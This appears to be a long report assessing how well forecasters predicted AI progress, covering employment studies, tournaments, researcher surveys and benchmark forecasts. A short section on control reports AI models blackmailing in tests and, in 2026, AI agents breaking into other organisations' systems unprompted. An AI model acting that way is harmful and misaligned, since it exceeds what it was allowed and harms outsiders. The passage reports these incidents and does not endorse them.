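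AI spread first roughly where Eloundou and colleagues had expected. They found high exposure in industries that process information, and by late 2025 about 33 percent of professional services firms and 30 percent of financial firms used AI. They had also warned that businesses would need time to reorganise around it. Under the old survey question, the share of firms using AI rose 2.7-fold in two years, while METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold. The share started at 3.7 percent, so it could have grown at most 27-fold, but it stayed far below that limit.

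In early 2024, few of the firms that used AI said they had reduced employment because of it, and they were more likely than other firms to be expanding. That doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since successful firms may be quicker to try new tools. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that adoption rose slowly in 2026, with the broader measure between 17 and 20 percent until May.

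### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most prominent evidence that AI was already reducing employment concerns workers aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Its first version, from August 2025, found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the November version found a 16 percent decline.

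"Relative" means compared with young people in less exposed occupations. If employment in the less exposed group rose from 100 to 110, a 16 percent gap would mean that employment in the exposed group fell about 8 percent, from 100 to 92.

Several details point to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady, and the losses were concentrated where AI takes over tasks instead of assisting with them. The pattern also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms. They accounted for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. But a firm that stopped hiring junior programmers for some other reason would look much the same in these data as one that had replaced them with AI.

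Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected as soon as the study came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves gave some of the strongest reasons for doubt in a later summary. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

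The timing also complicates the case that AI caused the decline. According to the Stanford research institute SIEPR, other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. A decline that started well before ChatGPT's release that November must have had another cause at first. In October 2025 Chandar, who co-wrote the paper, still saw "enormous uncertainty" about AI's effect on work (*AI and Labor Markets*, 2025).

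AI probably explains part of the employment gap for young workers, because the gap kept growing as the tools improved and spread. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reported a gap of 19 percent in data up to June 2026, but found no loss of jobs across the economy. Reading the letter as a forecast of mass unemployment by the end of 2025 was *too fast*, but expecting trouble for some workers first may well have been right.

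### Control over AI systems

The letter also claimed that, as of March 2023, not even the developers could reliably control their most powerful systems. The misbehaviour of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok that Yudkowsky and Soares later cited confirmed this, at least in a modest sense.

Losing control of civilisation would require an AI that people could neither correct nor switch off. That had not happened by December 2025, and alarming behaviour such as blackmail had occurred only in tests.

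The serious real-world incidents that developers have disclosed came in 2026, after the scoring window. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. The incidents showed that AI agents could harm outsiders without being told to. However, the companies could still stop the agents, so the incidents were far from the loss of control the letter warned of. Predicting a loss of control within two or three years of the letter was *too fast*, but the lack of disclosed serious incidents up to December 2025 was also a poor guide to 2026.

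## Forecasters who expected slower progress

Several predictions from 2023 and 2024 put AI's abilities or its effects on society too early, but many people who expected slower progress were wrong by at least as much. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, which was enough for gold.

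### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters made this prediction in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. Finally, the institute merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, who debated again and revised their forecasts.

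The institute gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. Because it could not wait until 2100 to find out who was right on the long-run questions, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

The participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual results. Domain experts are those forecasting in their own field.

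| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. On each of the four results, the domain experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Because the same advances in language models lie behind all four results, they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

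The experts may have done better on AI because they expected faster progress in whatever technology they studied, rather than because they knew more about AI. The climate questions suggest this explanation. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

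Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple forecast of no change or a simple extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

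### What the tournament forecast about AGI

For one question, the tournament's forecasters predicted when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 percent interval of 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval of 2029 to 2100. Metaculus had two lists of similar tests, and on the day the tournament closed, its crowd expected AI to pass the easier list by 2028 and the harder one by 2040.

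Both groups also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The superforecasters gave 1 percent and the AI experts gave 9 percent. Only five AI experts answered this question and only nine answered the one about the list of tasks, so replacing a few of them could have changed the expert figures considerably.

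One written argument for a late date was that the gains from scale might run out, so AI would need new breakthroughs. Other participants pointed to rapid recent progress, and the sceptics replied that this gave too much weight to a few years.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The spread of the superforecasters' opinions on the date for the list of tasks narrowed by 38 percent during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts widened by 35 percent.

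Participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than the others, so the benchmark results did not settle the argument about long-term risk.

### The surveys of AI researchers before and after GPT-4

The research group AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers much the same questions three times. Katja Grace, who leads the work, repeated her 2016 survey with identical wording in the summer of 2022, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, from October 2023, which had 2,778 respondents. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the second and third rounds.

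Their main question concerns high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second concerns full automation of labour, meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

| Survey | Machine intelligence, 10% chance | Machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
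|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The researchers' median date for machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months. But the date by which they gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving was later in 2023 than in 2016. In 2023 they were more confident that it would arrive by the middle of the century, but no more confident than in 2016 that it would arrive within the next few years.

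Both 50 percent dates from 2023 are decades away, so they are *not scorable*. The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive.

### Milestones that researchers placed too late

Grace and her team also asked about 39 specific tasks. They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it with less than a year's work, so an ability that a laboratory demonstrated in July 2025 had probably been feasible since some time in 2024.

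One task was to give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor. Grace and colleagues trimmed the most extreme answers and found that researchers' average estimate of the wait for this ability fell by five years between 2022 and 2023. A wait can't be negative, so the 2022 average must have been at least five years, which means 2027 or later. GPT-4 could arguably do this task in March 2023. The size of the fall is uncertain, with an interval of 1.1 to 8.9 years, but the researchers in 2022 seem to have expected slower progress on this task than actually occurred.

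Other tasks are hard to score because people disagree about whether AI has done them. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one person ran a few quick tests with ChatGPT and counted translation at the level of a bilingual amateur as achieved. The same person denied that AI had mastered the strategy game StarCraft, because DeepMind's program beat 99.8 percent of players but not the champions.

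The researchers expected original mathematics and physical work to take the longest. In 2023 they predicted that AI would install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, prove theorems fit for top journals in 22, and solve a long-standing open problem in 27. None of these dates has arrived, but the olympiad result suggests that AI will prove publishable theorems before 2045. Contest problems have known solutions, however, while research mathematicians must also find questions worth answering.

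### How the wording changes the date

In 2023, Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned survey respondents to one of two questions about when machine intelligence would arrive. Half named the year by which it would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of arriving. The others gave its probability by fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years. Because the assignment was random, the wording probably caused the difference.

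To combine the two, they fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival within t years. The published date is when F reaches one half, which was 24 years out, in 2047, with the two versions weighted equally. The date would have been about 2040 if every respondent had received the first version, and about 2057 if they had all received the second.

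The researchers expected machines to be capable of every occupation 69 years after they were capable of every task. This gap is even harder to explain, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The researchers answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the one on full automation, and thinking about those jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have included the time employers take to adopt machines, although the question's wording excluded it.

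Superforecasters also gave inconsistent forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, but only a 3 percent chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100.

Even the same people's forecasts can change for no obvious reason. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey in which the median forecast among researchers who had also taken part in the 2016 round moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small, and the change could have been due to chance.

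This makes 2047 a poor estimate of when machine intelligence will arrive, but it weakens the finding that opinion shifted after GPT-4 less. Among people who received the first version of the question in both years, the average date moved about 12 years earlier, with an interval of 8 to 17 years. Those who received the second version in 2023 still expected a shorter wait than the combined estimate from both versions in 2022. The wording greatly affects the estimated date, but comparing answers to the same wording removes most of that problem.

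### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters can learn from benchmark predictions within a year or two, much sooner than from predictions about 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress, and the actual scores fell in the extreme upper part of their forecast ranges. By the second year, the experts had corrected much of their error, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

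The bias towards slow progress was not universal. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no general tendency to expect too much or too little. If a crowd's forecasts are well calibrated, about one in ten results should land in each tenth of the predicted range, and the tournament's results were consistent with that pattern.

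People who forecast benchmark scores for 2025 had already seen GPT-4 and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column shows the gain forecasters expected divided by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
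| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on programming. The starting scores predate OpenAI's reported results for o3, which raised FrontierMath to 24 percent and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 percent, so anyone who forecast after those results had less progress left to predict. Still, these forecasters did far better than the tournament participants of 2022, who had never used ChatGPT.

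### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was among the most prominent sceptics of language models in 2023. He doubted the method more than the timing, since Yoshua Bengio reported that he and LeCun gave the same range for when human-level AI would arrive.

In the spring of 2023 LeCun argued that a program that writes one token after another is bound to go wrong in long answers, because errors compound over tokens as they did over AutoGPT's steps. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the errors are independent and the model cannot recover, then

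chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance. Better training reduces the error rate, but the chance of a right answer still falls exponentially with length.

This argument implies that longer outputs should be less reliable. Reasoning models contradict it, because they do better on hard problems by writing more, although they still produce one token at a time. The argument underestimated what this kind of model could do, and its weak point is the assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake.

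LeCun also argued more broadly that language models learn too little about the physical world from text, and that human-level AI would need a different design that could predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan. He could be right about this even though his argument about errors failed. A sceptic can cite GPT-5's inability to store long-term memories as a sign that something basic is missing. A defender of language models can reply that developers added reasoning without replacing the underlying network and may add memory the same way.

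The claim is *not scorable* through 2025, because no one had built human-level AI of either kind. Like Marcus's warnings of a plateau in 2024, it is also compatible with a great deal of progress before any limit is reached. Even building human-level AI might not settle it, since the two sides could disagree about whether a language model with a new memory system is still a language model.

### Errors in both directions

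The forecasts in these pages range from probabilities to dates, but those with a stated or implied probability can go on one scale. The scale measures how surprised a forecaster should have been:

surprise = −log₂(probability given to what happened)

An event that someone gave a 50 percent chance carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss. An event given a 25 percent chance carries 2 bits, and one given a 12.5 percent chance carries 3.

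| Who and when | What happened | Probability they gave it | Surprise (bits) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The MMLU result | 7.2% | 3.8 | Too slow |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Domain experts, 2022 | The MMLU result | 25% | 2.0 | Too slow |
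| Metaculus crowd, spring 2023 | No "weakly general AI" by the end of 2025 | About 50% | 1.0 | Too fast |
| Musk, April 2024 | No AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Below 50% | Over 1.0 | Too fast |
| AI researchers, 2016 | No high-level machine intelligence by 2025 | About 90% | 0.2 | Little |

People who expected too little progress made the largest measured errors, partly because superforecasters stated low probabilities, while the people who made the boldest claims about AGI rarely gave a number. Musk said only "probably". If he meant 90 percent, his surprise was 3.3 bits, close to the superforecasters' surprise on the MATH benchmark. Someone 95 percent sure of Chen's rumour that GPT-5 would be AGI would have been surprised by 4.3 bits.

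The errors also differ by type of forecast. People underestimated progress on tests with fixed questions and checkable answers, where reinforcement learning later worked best, and overestimated progress toward AGI and other outcomes that depend on many abilities at once. An average over both types would mostly reflect how many forecasts of each type it included.

### Wrong about benchmarks, right about AGI so far

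A superforecaster who was badly wrong about MMLU did not have to conclude that AGI was near. The rules of probability limit how far one result can move a coherent forecaster:

P(AGI by 2030, given the result) ≤ P(AGI by 2030) / P(the result)

After the MMLU result, a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 should be at most their earlier probability of AGI divided by their earlier probability of the result. It reaches that limit only if AGI by 2030 would have made the result certain. The limit is 14 percent for someone who held the superforecasters' medians of 1 percent for AGI and 7.2 percent for the result, and 36 percent for someone who held the domain experts' medians of 9 and 25 percent. Several surprising results together could justify a larger change, but each adds less if the same advance caused them all.

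High scores probably justify changing an AGI forecast by much less than the limit, because they are also likely if AGI remains far off. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but still rated it far from AGI. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated progress in mathematics by years and still been right that the slowest-improving abilities would delay AGI beyond 2025.

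That defence applies only to the years so far. In October 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave a 50 percent chance that the criteria in its stronger question would be met by November 2030, and Hadshar considers those criteria harder to meet than the tournament's own list of tasks. The superforecasters had given only about a 5 percent chance that AI would complete that list before 2035. If the crowd is even roughly right, the superforecasters underestimated progress towards general AI as well as progress on benchmarks.
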